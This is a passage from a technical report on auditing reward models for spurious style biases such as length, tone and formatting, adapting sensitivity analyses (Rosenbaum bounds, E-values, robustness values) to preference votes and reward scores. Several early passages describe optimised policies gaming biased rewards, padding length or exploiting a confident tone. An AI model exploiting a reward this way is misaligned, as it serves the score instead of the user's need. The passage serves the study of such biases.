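The correlation between length and the remaining bonus is exactly zero, so a correlation check would pass this correction. Yet a 300-word response still scores half a point more than a response of either of the other two lengths, and a policy optimised against the corrected score would learn to write 300 words even when the question didn't need them. ODIN's training term uses the same kind of correlation, so it could miss a bias of this shape. An auditor should look at average scores across the whole range of lengths,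 and preferably for each type of prompt as well.

Coarse or inaccurate measurement also leaves bias behind. In the second invented table, voters judged by tone alone, yet the correct response won 58% of the time. Splitting the pairs by tone showed that the apparent preference for correctness was false, because the correct response won 70% of the time in one group and 30% in the other, which averages to 50%.

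That split assumed perfect labels for tone. If the labels instead come from an AI model that identifies the more confident response 80% of the time, the two win rates become 66.1% and 44.7%, which average to 55.4%. About two-thirds of the false preference for correctness remains, even though the auditor has controlled for the right feature with a usually accurate label. The same concern applies to the five classes of tone that Chen and colleagues use, since tone can vary within a class and the labelling model can misclassify a response. Counts are more reliable but also coarse, since a count of headers doesn't distinguish headers that organise a long answer from headers that clutter a short one.

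Corrections can also go too far. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that people want long answers to some prompts, such as a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, but not to others, such as a narrow factual question. They trained reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between answers to questions, and compared their own design with ODIN and with a method that balances the training data. Their design has a third head that determines from the prompt how much length should count.

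| Reward model | Agreement with votes | Correlation of score with length | Average length after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 |
| Adjusted to the prompt | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 |

Bu and colleagues read the fall in agreement with the votes under the first two corrections as a loss of legitimate information about length. They may be right, but the fall alone can't establish this, because even a perfect correction would lower agreement if voters like length for its own sake. They also report that both corrections more than doubled the error rate on "length-sensitive" pairs, from 19% to about 45%. However, they sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, so a model that favours length will do well on some of them almost by construction.

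The optimised policies provide somewhat better evidence. The policy's responses had an average length of 198 before optimisation, so the balanced data made them much shorter than they were at the start. When GPT-4o compared each policy with the one optimised against the uncorrected model, the balanced-data policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%, and the prompt-adjusted model's won 37% and lost 28%. AI judges tend to rate verbose responses higher, which particularly disadvantages the balanced-data policy because its responses are less than half as long as those of the policy it was compared with.

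If the two corrections did lower quality, they may have overcorrected and removed length that readers needed, or the policy may have started to exploit another spurious feature, such as a confident tone. The only style feature Bu and colleagues measured in the optimised responses was length, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

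## Bounding hidden influence in paired comparisons

To bound the influence of hidden features, an auditor calculates how strong they would have to be to produce the observed result if the attribute under study had no effect. This method, called sensitivity analysis, dates from the argument over smoking in the 1950s.

Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some constitutional trait, such as a gene, might lead people to smoke and also give them cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered Fisher without finding or measuring the trait. Suppose that smoking is harmless and only the trait raises the risk of cancer. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the trait, smokers will get cancer nine times as often if people without the trait never get it, and less than nine times as often if they sometimes do.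 A trait that accounts for a ninefold difference must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers, and by a similar argument it must multiply the risk of cancer at least ninefold. The reporting guide *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* still uses Cornfield's argument to explain sensitivity analysis to epidemiologists. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, writes that the argument "dealt a deathblow" to Fisher's hypothesis.

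Later methods follow the same pattern. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) sets out the steps. The analyst assumes hidden confounding of a certain strength, recalculates the effect, and increases the strength until the effect could be zero. A subject expert then judges whether confounding that strong is plausible. The paper applies this approach to machine learning, to work out how unfair a predictor designed to be fair could become if its designers had overlooked a confounder.

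### Rosenbaum's bounds for matched pairs

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a version of sensitivity analysis for studies that pair each treated person with an untreated person who is alike on everything measured. If the two have no hidden differences either, each was equally likely to be the treated one. Rosenbaum's sensitivity parameter, Γ, is the largest factor by which hidden differences could multiply those odds. At Γ = 1, each person's chance of being the treated one is 50%. At Γ = 2, it could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, and in general it is at most Γ/(1+Γ).

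Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison apply this to 36,975 pairs, each with one smoker and one non-smoker. In 122 pairs exactly one person had lung cancer, and in 110 of these it was the smoker. If smoking had no effect and there were no hidden differences, it would be the smoker in about 61 of the 122 pairs. With Γ = 5, still assuming no effect, hidden differences could make it the smoker up to 83% of the time, but even then the probability of a count of 110 or more would be only 2.3%. With Γ = 5.5 the probability rises to 5.2%, and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. The smallest Γ at which a result loses significance is its *sensitivity value*, as *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* explains.

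Other findings are much more fragile. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) examined whether making pupils in Chile repeat a grade reduces their chance of repeating another later. The evidence that it does looked strong but held only up to Γ = 1.34.

### Votes as matched pairs

A vote between two responses has the same form as a smoking pair. The version below for preference votes is this report's own adaptation and does not come from Rosenbaum or the preference-learning literature. It uses only pairs in which exactly one response has the attribute.

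| Smoking study | Preference data |
|---|---|
| Two similar people | Two responses to the same prompt |
| Which of them smokes | Which response has the attribute |
| Which of them gets lung cancer | Which response wins |
| Pairs where both or neither get cancer (dropped) | Ties (dropped) |

If the attribute has no effect on votes, the winning response would have won without it. Hidden features can still raise the probability that the winner has the attribute above 1/2, but to no more than Γ/(1+Γ).

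The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same limit. Suppose hidden features give the response with the attribute a score advantage of h, and the attribute itself adds nothing. That response then wins with odds of exp(h), so Γ is the exponential of the largest h the auditor is willing to allow. For example, Γ = 1.35 corresponds to an advantage of 0.30, the same as the length bonus in the earlier examples. With that bonus, best-of-4 selection chose a long response 94% of the time, so a hidden advantage that has a small effect on the votes can still have a large effect after optimisation.

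Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share a topic and difficulty but can differ in everything the writer controls, including tone, structure and the choice of examples. Γ covers all of these differences together, along with the voter's tastes, such as an expert's liking for jargon.

### A worked example

Suppose the response with the attribute wins 600 of 1,000 pairs. For each value of Γ, the table gives the highest win rate that hidden features alone could produce and the probability of 600 or more wins at that rate.

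| Γ | Highest win rate with no effect | Probability of 600 or more wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | below 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | below 0.001 |
| 1.3 | 56.5% | 0.014 |
| 1.35 | 57.4% | 0.054 |
| 1.4 | 58.3% | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 60.0% | 0.51 |

At Γ = 1.5, hidden features alone could produce 600 wins on average, enough to explain the whole result. A Γ of about 1.35 is enough to remove significance at the one-sided 5% level. The Wisconsin lecture notes give the same figure for a study of whether military service leads people to smoke more, and describe that study's conclusion as "sensitive to unmeasured biases".

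Collecting more votes raises the sensitivity value only a little. If the response with the attribute won 60,000 of 100,000 pairs, the value would rise to about 1.48, and it could not exceed 1.5 at a 60% win rate with any number of votes. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If a few visitors cast most of the votes, 1,000 pairs contain less information than 1,000 independent pairs would, and the true sensitivity value is below 1.35.

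An auditor can judge whether 1.35 is large by comparing it with the known influence of a feature such as length. The rule favouring longer responses matched 57.1% of Chatbot Arena votes, or odds of 1.33. A hidden feature of that strength would fall just short of 1.35, even if it always accompanied the attribute. It would produce about 571 wins on its own, with a 3.4% probability of 600 or more. But the gap between 1.33 and 1.35 is smaller than the sampling error in the 57.1% figure. The attribute's own effect would also be much smaller than it looks, because dividing the observed odds of 1.5 by 1.33 leaves 1.13, a win rate of 53%.

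Although one hidden feature as strong as length could not explain the result, two could. If both always accompany the attribute and each affects the vote independently of the other, their odds multiply to 1.33 × 1.33 = 1.77, which would produce about 639 wins, more than the 600 observed. An auditor would therefore need a good reason to believe that no second such feature exists.

### Splitting Γ into two strengths

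Few features accompany an attribute every time, so it helps to separate how often a hidden feature goes along with the attribute from how strongly it sways votes. Let Λ be the odds that the response with the attribute, rather than its rival, has the hidden feature. Let Δ be the odds that the response with the hidden feature wins. Then

Γ = (ΛΔ + 1) / (Λ + Δ)

The second invented table shows where this comes from. The correct response sounded more confident in 70% of pairs, so Λ = 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The confident response won 70% of the time, so Δ is also 2.33. The correct response could win by being the more confident one when confidence won (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or the less confident one when confidence lost (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). Its total chance of winning is therefore 58%, or odds of 1.38, which matches the formula.

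When Λ and Δ are equal, each must be Γ + √(Γ² − 1), which is about 2.26 for Γ = 1.35 in the worked example. A hidden feature would have to occur in the response with the attribute in 69% of pairs, and the response with the hidden feature would have to win 69% of the time. To explain the whole result, both figures would have to be 72%.

Γ cannot exceed the smaller of the two strengths, so a feature with length's Δ of 1.33 cannot produce a Γ of 1.35, however closely it follows the attribute. Several features together can, even if each follows the attribute loosely. For example, if two hidden features are each as strong as length and independently accompany the attribute in 80% of pairs, each alone produces odds of 1.19, but together they produce about 1.40, which is enough to remove significance.

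Γ also describes the worst pair in the data, not the average one. For example, the rule favouring numbered lists matched 62.3% of Chatbot Arena votes where it applied, which gives odds of 1.65, above the 1.5 needed to explain the worked example. But the rule applied to only 45.5% of pairs. A hidden feature that behaved the same way and always accompanied the attribute would produce about 556 wins in 1,000, well short of 600. An auditor who compared 1.65 with 1.5 would wrongly conclude that this feature could fully explain the example.

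*Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) addresses this problem by limiting the bias in most pairs and allowing any amount in the rest. Suppose hidden features fully determine the outcome of 100 of the 1,000 pairs, always in favour of the response with the attribute. The remaining 900 pairs contain 500 wins and 400 losses, so a Γ of 1.25 in those pairs is enough to explain the result. This version suits preference data, where a few pairs may contain something decisive, such as a refusal to answer, while most differ only slightly.

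### The E-value

Epidemiologists more often report a single number, the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. For votes, the risk ratio (RR) is the win rate of responses with the attribute divided by the win rate of those without it. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden feature would need to have with both the attribute and the outcome to explain away the observed risk ratio.

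To derive it, suppose again that the attribute has no effect. A hidden feature is u times as common among responses with the attribute, and responses that have the feature win w times as often as those that don't. The feature does the most damage when every response with the attribute has it, in which case a fraction 1/u of the others have it too. If responses without the feature win at a rate r, the two groups win at these rates:

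with the attribute: w × r

without the attribute: r × (1 + (w − 1)/u)

Dividing the first by the second gives the largest risk ratio the feature can produce:

uw / (u + w − 1)

Ding and VanderWeele prove in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) that the same limit holds for confounders of any form, including several at once. As w grows without limit the expression approaches u, which is Cornfield's inequality. Setting u and w both equal to E, and the whole expression equal to the observed RR, gives E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0. The solution is

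E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

In the worked example, responses with the attribute win 60% of the time and the others 40%, so RR = 1.5 and E = 2.37. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. The one-sided limit of about 1.35 gives an E-value of roughly 2.0.

Many studies report odds ratios (OR) instead of risk ratios. For outcomes that occur more than 15% of the time, VanderWeele and Ding suggest using √OR as an approximate risk ratio. The odds of winning are 600/400 = 1.5 with the attribute and 400/600 = 0.67 without it, so OR = 2.25 and √OR = 1.5. The approximation is exact for paired votes because one response's win is the other's loss. But a Bradley–Terry regression reports the odds within a pair, which are already 1.5. An auditor who took the square root of those odds would get an E-value of 1.75, which is too low.

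A more serious problem with using E-values for votes is that their derivation assumes a response's chance of winning depends only on its own features, when it also depends on its rival's. Suppose all 1,000 responses with the attribute have a hidden feature, and so do 553 of their rivals. Voters choose at random when both responses have the feature, and otherwise choose the one that has it 72.4% of the time. The response with the attribute then wins 600 pairs. Yet the feature is only 1.81 times as common among responses with the attribute as among their rivals, and rivals that have it win only 1.81 times as often as rivals that don't. Both ratios are below the E-value of 2.37, so the feature would seem too weak to explain the result. Γ is safer for votes because it describes the difference between the two responses in a pair. For reward scores, which are continuous, a regression-based measure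 called the robustness value fits better than either.

### E-values for a language model's shortcuts

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) used E-values to assess unmeasured confounders in language models' answers. They asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and measured how far the answers depended on three shortcuts: the order in which the question named the options, how famous each option was, and how closely its name was associated with words like "longest". They balanced the data so that the shortcuts were uncorrelated with one another and with whether the model knew the right figures.

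Option order had the largest effect. The smallest Qwen3 model tested was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct option appeared in the position the model preferred, which gives an E-value of 3.28. The E-values for fame and word association were about 1.1 to 1.6.

The E-value of 3.28 adds little, because Lehmann and colleagues asked every question in both orders. Both versions compared the same two rivers, so the design rules out confounding by differences between the rivers. The E-value is more useful for fame, which researchers can't change. Questions where the more famous river is also the longer one may be easier for other reasons, such as a wider gap between the two lengths. The E-values for fame are low, so a fairly weak confounder of this kind could explain the effect.

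### Objections to E-values

In *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies* (2019), Ioannidis, Tan and Blum argue that the E-value formula is so easy to apply that researchers may stop thinking about what the confounders might be. They recommend existing methods with carefully chosen assumptions instead. Their survey, *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (2020), found 516 E-values in 87 papers. Only 14 of those papers concluded that confounding was likely to threaten a main result.

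Some researchers also treat a particular E-value as a minimum threshold, although VanderWeele and Ding proposed none. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* describes 1.25 as the threshold typically required of potentially causal effects. In preference data, a win rate of 52% would meet that threshold.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that the survey documents real misuse. They note that 33 of the 87 papers gave an E-value only for the estimate, not the confidence interval, and that only 34 named a specific confounder they had left out. But they argue that the usual alternative is worse, since 52 of 69 comparison papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding.

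A second objection is that an E-value doesn't indicate how plausible hidden confounding is. It depends only on the risk ratio, so a study with careful controls and a study with none can have the same E-value. VanderWeele and Mathur reply that researchers should provide the context by naming the confounders they suspect and comparing the E-value with the effects of features they measured. An auditor could use length, formatting and tone for this comparison. A 60% win rate among responses matched on those three is stronger evidence than a raw 60%, because a hidden feature could explain it only through influence it doesn't share with them.

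This reply is weaker when there are many hidden features. VanderWeele and Mathur concede that several unmeasured confounders can have a very large combined effect, in which case even a large E-value provides little evidence. They write that if three or four important confounders are known to be missing, the data probably cannot answer the question. Preference data often come close to this situation, because jargon, flattery, hedging and the use of examples could all sway votes, and few datasets record any of them.

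An E-value can also be high when the outcome measure is flawed. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained a system on the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to choose drugs that prevent blood clots. The reward was based mainly on how disabled patients were after three months. With one version of the reward, the system appeared to outperform doctors by 0.0101 points, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of 18.37. But the reward largely reflected how ill patients were on arrival. After Rhee subtracted the part that their initial condition predicted, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant.

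The figure of 18.37 is not comparable with ordinary E-values. Rhee obtained a risk ratio by dividing the estimate by its standard error and taking the exponential. Standard errors shrink as data accumulate, so this risk ratio can grow while the effect stays the same. VanderWeele and Ding's conversion for continuous outcomes divides by the standard deviation of the outcome, which does not systematically shrink with more data.

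Rhee's main point does not depend on that calculation. An E-value concerns confounders that affect both the treatment and the outcome, and using one assumes that the outcome is the right thing to measure. Suppose an auditor finds that explaining an answer raises its reward score, and that only very strong confounding could account for this. The score may still be a poor measure of quality, because the reward model learned it from votes that favoured length. VanderWeele and Ding list measurement error among the problems an E-value does not address. An auditor therefore has to check the reward separately, for example by comparing scores with expert-verified answers.

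### Bounds on the value of a policy

The bounds so far concern the effect of one attribute. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan proposed in 2006, extends the idea to the average outcome that a policy would achieve. Suppose 1,000 users each choose one of two language models, 500 choose model A, and 350 of those are satisfied. If the choice were unrelated to satisfaction, 70% of all users would be satisfied with A. The marginal sensitivity model lets hidden traits multiply or divide each user's odds of choosing A by up to Γ. With Γ = 1.5, a user's chance of choosing A could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, so each user who chose A could represent between 1.67 and 2.5 users instead of 2. In the worst case, the 150 dissatisfied users represent 375 users, and 62.5% of all users would be satisfied with A. In the best case, they represent 250, and 75% of all users would be satisfied.

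Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive the tightest such bounds for policies that choose among any fixed number of options, and use them to find the policy with the best worst case. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, do the same for two options. They suggest choosing the sensitivity parameter by leaving out each measured characteristic in turn and measuring how much the estimated odds change. Accounting for confounding can reverse a recommendation. In data on Head Start, an American preschool programme, a standard method assigned no children to it, while the robust method gave priority to those from poorer families.

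Rosenbaum's Γ limits how much two matched people can differ, whereas Γ in the marginal model limits how far each person can differ from the average for similar people. Under the marginal model, two similar people could therefore differ by a factor of up to Γ², so an auditor should not carry a value of Γ from one method to the other.

An auditor could adapt these bounds to a system that sends each prompt to one of several existing models, using logs in which users chose the model themselves. Bounding the value of an optimised policy is much harder, because the policy may produce responses unlike any in the logs. Hess and colleagues' method still assumes overlap, and no choice of Γ can compensate for the lack of ratings for such responses.

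## Bounding hidden influence in regressions of reward scores

An auditor can use ordinary linear regression to estimate how much an attribute adds to a reward score. Across pairs of responses to the same prompt, the auditor regresses the difference in score on the differences in the attribute, length, headers and any other measured style features. The coefficient on the attribute is the estimate. If the regression leaves out a feature that is correlated with the attribute and also affects the score, the coefficient will be wrong by an amount called *omitted-variable bias*. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) developed a way to bound this bias in *Making sense of sensitivity*. They had social science data in mind, so applying their method to reward scores is an adaptation.

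### The bias from a missing feature

Suppose the correct regression is

score difference = τ × attribute + β × style + γ × hidden feature + residual

where every term is a difference between the two responses and τ is the effect the auditor wants to know. The auditor has no data on the hidden feature, but it has some linear relationship with the variables in the regression:

hidden feature = δ × attribute + ψ × style + remainder

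Substituting the second equation into the first gives

score difference = (τ + γδ) × attribute + (β + γψ) × style + leftover

A regression without the hidden feature therefore estimates τ + γδ instead of τ, so its bias is γδ. Cinelli and Hazlett describe this bias as the hidden feature's "impact times its imbalance". The impact, γ, is how much the feature adds to the score, and the imbalance, δ, is how much more of the feature there is in responses with the attribute than in those without it.

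A reward model that reproduces the votes in the second invented table, where only tone mattered, adds 0.85 to the score for confidence and nothing for correctness. The correct response was the more confident one in 70% of pairs and the less confident one in 30%, so the imbalance is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A regression on correctness alone would give correctness a coefficient of 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34, which is entirely bias because its true effect is 0.

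Freidling and Zhao (2023), in *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations*, trace a version of this formula to 1938. They note that it follows from the definition of linear regression and does not require the true relationship to be linear. It therefore holds for reward models, which are neural networks. They also track the sign of the bias. If a hidden feature accompanies the attribute but lowers the score, the attribute's true effect is larger than the estimate.

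### The robustness value

It is hard to judge plausible values of γ and δ for a feature like flattery, which has no natural unit. Doubling the scale on which the auditor measures flattery would halve γ and double δ. Cinelli and Hazlett replace both with *partial R²* values, which have no units. A partial R² is the share of the variance left over by the other variables that one more variable explains. The bias depends on two of them:

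- R²(score) is the share of the leftover variance in score differences that the hidden feature explains, given the attribute and the measured style features.
- R²(attribute) is the share of the leftover variance in the attribute that it explains, given the measured style features.

The size of the bias is then

standard error × √df × √( R²(score) × R²(attribute) / (1 − R²(attribute)) )

The standard error is for the attribute's coefficient, and the degrees of freedom (df) are the number of pairs minus the number of coefficients.

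The *robustness value* (RV) is the strength at which a hidden feature could cancel the estimate if both shares were equal. The estimate equals t standard errors, where t is its t-statistic, so the bias cancels it when RV/√(1 − RV) = |t|/√df. Writing f for |t|/√df and solving for RV gives

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Suppose an attribute's coefficient has t = 10 with 10,000 degrees of freedom. Then f = 0.1 and RV is about 9.5%. A hidden feature that explains 9.5% of the leftover variance in both the attribute and the score could cancel the estimate, but one that explains less of both could not. To find how strong a feature would have to be to make the result lose significance at the 5% level, the auditor subtracts 1.96/√df from f and recalculates RV, which gives 7.7%.

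Chance alone would produce a t-statistic of 10 far less than once in a billion times, but a moderate hidden feature could account for it. The table shows how the robustness value for the same t-statistic changes with the amount of data.

| Degrees of freedom | RV for t = 10 | RV for losing significance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| 1,000 | 27.0% | 22.4% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

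Collecting more pairs reduces the standard error but not the bias. With more data, a smaller effect can therefore reach the same t-statistic, and a weaker hidden feature can explain it. Furia and Torkar (2025), in *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering*, warn that extra data can make a biased estimate look more reliable than it is. Auditors can easily be misled this way because they can score as many responses as they like.

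Cinelli and Hazlett's own example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages favoured peace more than those who escaped injury. The t-statistic is only 4.18, but with 783 degrees of freedom the robustness value is 13.9%, higher than in the example with t = 10. They decline to name a safe value, and even 15% may not be reassuring if nobody understands what determined who received the treatment.

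The formula for losing significance assumes ordinary standard errors, which are usually too small when many pairs share a prompt. In the tutorial for their free software package *sensemakr*, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett recommend the bootstrap for such cases. The auditor repeatedly resamples whole prompts, with all their pairs, and recalculates the bias-adjusted estimate each time.

### Reward scores have no noise

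In a survey, some of the variance that a regression leaves unexplained is noise, such as a misunderstood question, which does not bias the coefficient. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so all of the unexplained variance must come from features of the text that the auditor has not measured or has entered in the wrong form. For example, the auditor may have fitted a straight line for length when the bonus for length levels off.

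The robustness value is therefore too optimistic for reward scores, because it assumes that hidden features explain no more of the score than of the attribute. Cinelli and Hazlett propose a second measure for the extreme case in which hidden features explain all of the score's residual variance. To cancel the estimate, these features must then explain f²/(1 + f²) of the attribute's residual variance, which is about 1% with t = 10 and 10,000 degrees of freedom.

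| Share of leftover score variance that hidden features explain | Share of the attribute's leftover variance needed to cancel the estimate |
|---|---|
| 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 25% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 1.0% |

A high robustness value can be misleading. For the reward model that rewards only confidence, the coefficient on correctness has a robustness value of 35%, well above the Darfur study's, although correctness has no effect on reward. Tone explains only 16% of the variance in correctness, but it explains all of the residual variance in reward.

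The extreme case depends on the hidden features' combined contribution to the score, which is a single number for each pair, so the features need not all accompany the attribute. A residual may contain the effects of thousands of features, some favouring responses with the attribute and others favouring responses without it. In the example with t = 10, the attribute's effect could be zero if this combined contribution had a correlation of 0.1 with the attribute after adjustment for measured style. An auditor would struggle to rule out such a weak correlation between correctness and the sum of everything else that affects the score.

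Auditors also have to judge weak features together. Suppose ten unrelated hidden features each explain 1% of the leftover variance in both the attribute and the score. Each alone would change the estimate in the example by about a tenth, but all ten acting in the same direction would cancel it. Cinelli and Hazlett show that their formula covers any number of hidden features if the auditor enters the shares of variance that the whole group explains. For a group, the formula gives an upper limit on the change in the estimate, since the features that affect the score most may not be the ones most strongly associated with the attribute.

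Unlike survey researchers, auditors can go back to the responses and measure more features. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) explains when this helps. Adding a feature that predicts the score reduces the score's unexplained variance, and so reduces the possible bias, but adding one that predicts the attribute leaves less variation in the attribute for estimating its effect, which magnifies the bias from whatever is still unmeasured.

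### Comparing hidden features with length

Auditors may have a view on whether a hidden feature could be as strong as length, though few could say whether it might explain 4% of the variance in correctness. Cinelli and Hazlett turn such comparisons into bounds. In the Darfur study they used gender as the benchmark, because attackers singled out women for sexual violence and gender was probably the most important visible characteristic within a village. A hidden factor as strong as gender would leave 77% of the estimate, one twice as strong 55%, and one three times as strong 32%.

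A simulation by Cinelli and Hazlett shows why dropping a known feature and seeing how far the coefficient moves is a misleading way to make this comparison. In the simulation, the attribute has no effect on the outcome, but a known feature and a hidden feature, equally strong and unrelated to each other, both raise the attribute and the outcome.

| Features in the regression | Coefficient on the attribute |
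|---|---|
| Attribute only | 0.67 |
| Attribute and known feature | 0.50 |
| Attribute, known feature and hidden feature | 0 |

An analyst without data on the hidden feature would see the coefficient change by 0.17 when the known feature is dropped. The analyst might conclude that an equally strong hidden feature would lower the estimate from 0.50 to 0.33, but it would reduce it to zero. Cinelli and Hazlett examine a more careful version of this shortcut, which assumes that the hidden feature has the same two partial R² values as the known one. That version still gives an estimate of 0.31 instead of zero.

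| | Share of the attribute's leftover variance | Share of the outcome's leftover variance |
|---|---|---|
| Known feature, as the analyst measures it | 33% | 10% |
| Hidden feature, in truth | 50% | 33% |

The shares differ for two reasons. First, the known feature, the hidden feature and noise each account for a third of the variance in the attribute, so once the regression includes the known feature, the hidden feature accounts for half of the remaining variance. Second, the analyst measures the known feature but not the hidden one. Among cases with the same amount of the attribute, those with more of the known feature tend to have less of the hidden one. Because the hidden feature also raises the outcome, the regression underestimates the known feature's effect.

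The formal benchmark corrects for both problems. If the known feature explains a share R² of the attribute's variance, a hidden feature k times as strong explains k × R²/(1 − R²) of the remaining variance. In the simulation, this is 50%. A similar but longer adjustment gives 33% for the outcome, and the bound correctly reaches zero. The *sensemakr* package does these calculations.

In the example with t = 10, suppose length explains 4% of the leftover variance in the attribute and 10% in the score. The formal benchmark implies that a hidden feature as strong as length would explain 4.2% and 12.1%, respectively. It could remove 72% of the estimate, and one twice as strong could reverse its sign. If the auditor assumes that hidden features explain all the leftover variance in the score, only how strongly they relate to the attribute, compared with length, matters. They could then cancel the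 estimate if they were about a quarter as strongly related to the attribute as length is.

The benchmark assumes that the hidden feature is unrelated to the measured ones, or else it covers only the part of the hidden feature that they do not predict. It also depends on which measured feature the auditor chooses, and Cinelli and Hazlett warn that a weak benchmark makes a result look more robust than it is. Length may be too weak a benchmark for newer reward models, some of which no longer favour long responses. The method allows the auditor to set a stricter benchmark by using length, formatting and tone together.

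### Why the method does not carry over to logistic regression

Cinelli and Hazlett derive their formulas for linear regression and leave nonlinear models to future work. Regressions of votes, such as Arena's style control, are usually logistic. An attribute's coefficient in a logistic regression can change when a new feature is added, even if that feature is unrelated to the attribute and so causes no confounding.

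Suppose an attribute adds 1 point to a response's score. A hidden feature adds 2 points to the response with the attribute in half the pairs and to its rival in the other half. The response with the attribute therefore leads by 3 points in the first half and trails by 1 in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it wins 95% of votes in the first half and 27% in the second, or 61% overall. A logistic regression gives the attribute a coefficient of 1 if it includes the hidden feature and 0.45 if it doesn't. An auditor would be wrong to interpret this change as confounding. A linear regression of the score differences gives 1 in both cases.

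An auditor who has only votes can use Γ, which does not depend on a regression coefficient, or run a linear regression on the votes, coded as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The regression measures the attribute's effect on the win rate, and the bias formula applies to it. Because votes contain noise, assuming that hidden features explain the whole residual is more pessimistic for votes than for reward scores.

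### Plots and bounds for flexible models

A linear regression may describe a reward model badly, for instance if headers raise the scores of long responses and lower those of short ones. *Sense and Sensitivity Analysis* (Veitch and Zaveri, 2020) presents a method that works with any predictive model, including random forests and neural networks. The analyst fits one model to predict the outcome and another to predict which cases have the attribute, and the method needs only their predictions.

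Veitch and Zaveri call the result an *Austen plot*. One axis shows how much of the leftover variance in the outcome a hidden feature explains. The other shows how much the feature would improve predictions of which cases have the attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1. A curve marks every combination of the two strengths that would produce a bias of a chosen size, usually the size of the estimate. Dots show the strengths of the measured features. In a study of blood pressure drugs, only the dot for age was near the curve, so the conclusion that the drugs work depends on whether a hidden factor as influential as age is plausible.

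Veitch and Zaveri recommend grouping related features, because a feature can look unimportant when others that overlap with it are included. An auditor might put headers, lists and bold text in one group. To test the method, they removed a known confounder from each of three datasets and compared the predicted bias with the actual change in the estimate. The predicted bias was larger every time (for example, $987 against $526 in a study of job training and earnings). Three datasets are not much evidence for a general rule, but they expect the method to usually overestimate bias because their model does not let a confounder's effects cancel out, as they often do in reality.

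The dots have the same weakness as the informal benchmark, because they show each measured feature's strength as estimated without the hidden one. Veitch and Zaveri acknowledge this but are unsure how much it matters in practice. If the hidden feature is related to a measured one, as wealth is to education, leaving it out tends to make the measured one look stronger, which makes the comparison more cautious. They advise using the plots only for conclusions that would be obvious to an expert, and not to claim, for example, that a hidden confounder could be at most 90% as strong as age.

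Chernozhukov and colleagues generalise the bias formula itself. Their version applies to average effects, such as the average change in score from adding an attribute, and allows flexible models for both the score and the attribute. The bias is the product of four terms:

bias = ρ × C(score) × C(attribute) × S

The auditor estimates the scale S from the data. C(score) and C(attribute) measure how much the hidden features would improve the models of the score and the attribute, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two models. If ρ is zero, hidden features cause no bias, even if they explain all of the leftover variance in both the score and the attribute. This could happen if the attribute is common in responses with either very little or a lot of jargon, while the score rises steadily with jargon. An auditor who knows nothing about ρ sets it to 1.

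Chernozhukov and colleagues apply their formula to the effect of eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension, on people's savings. Eligible people had $19,559 more in net financial assets, and about $9,000 more after adjustment for income, age and other characteristics. The robustness value for losing significance was 5.4%. They then considered the specific threat that firms offering these pensions also pay matching contributions. They calculated from the maximum size of these contributions that hidden characteristics of firms might explain about 4% of the leftover variance in savings, and assumed 3% for eligibility. The bias could then be as large as $4,196, so the effect would still be positive. This argument is stronger than a comparison with a measured feature because it starts from a known mechanism. An auditor could do the same for a suspected flattery bonus by estimating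 its size from a small set of rewrites.

Analysts have to reinterpret C(attribute) for each type of effect, according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025), which extends the approach to studies that compare changes over time. A value that seems plausible for a linear coefficient may not be plausible for an average effect.

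### Treating the rest of the text as the confounder

In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) treat everything in a text except the attribute being studied as a possible confounder, whereas auditors usually start with a list of style features and worry about what it omits. They define the *isolated effect* of an attribute as its average effect when the rest of the text varies in the same way with and without it. They assume that all confounding is in the text, which is true for reward scores.

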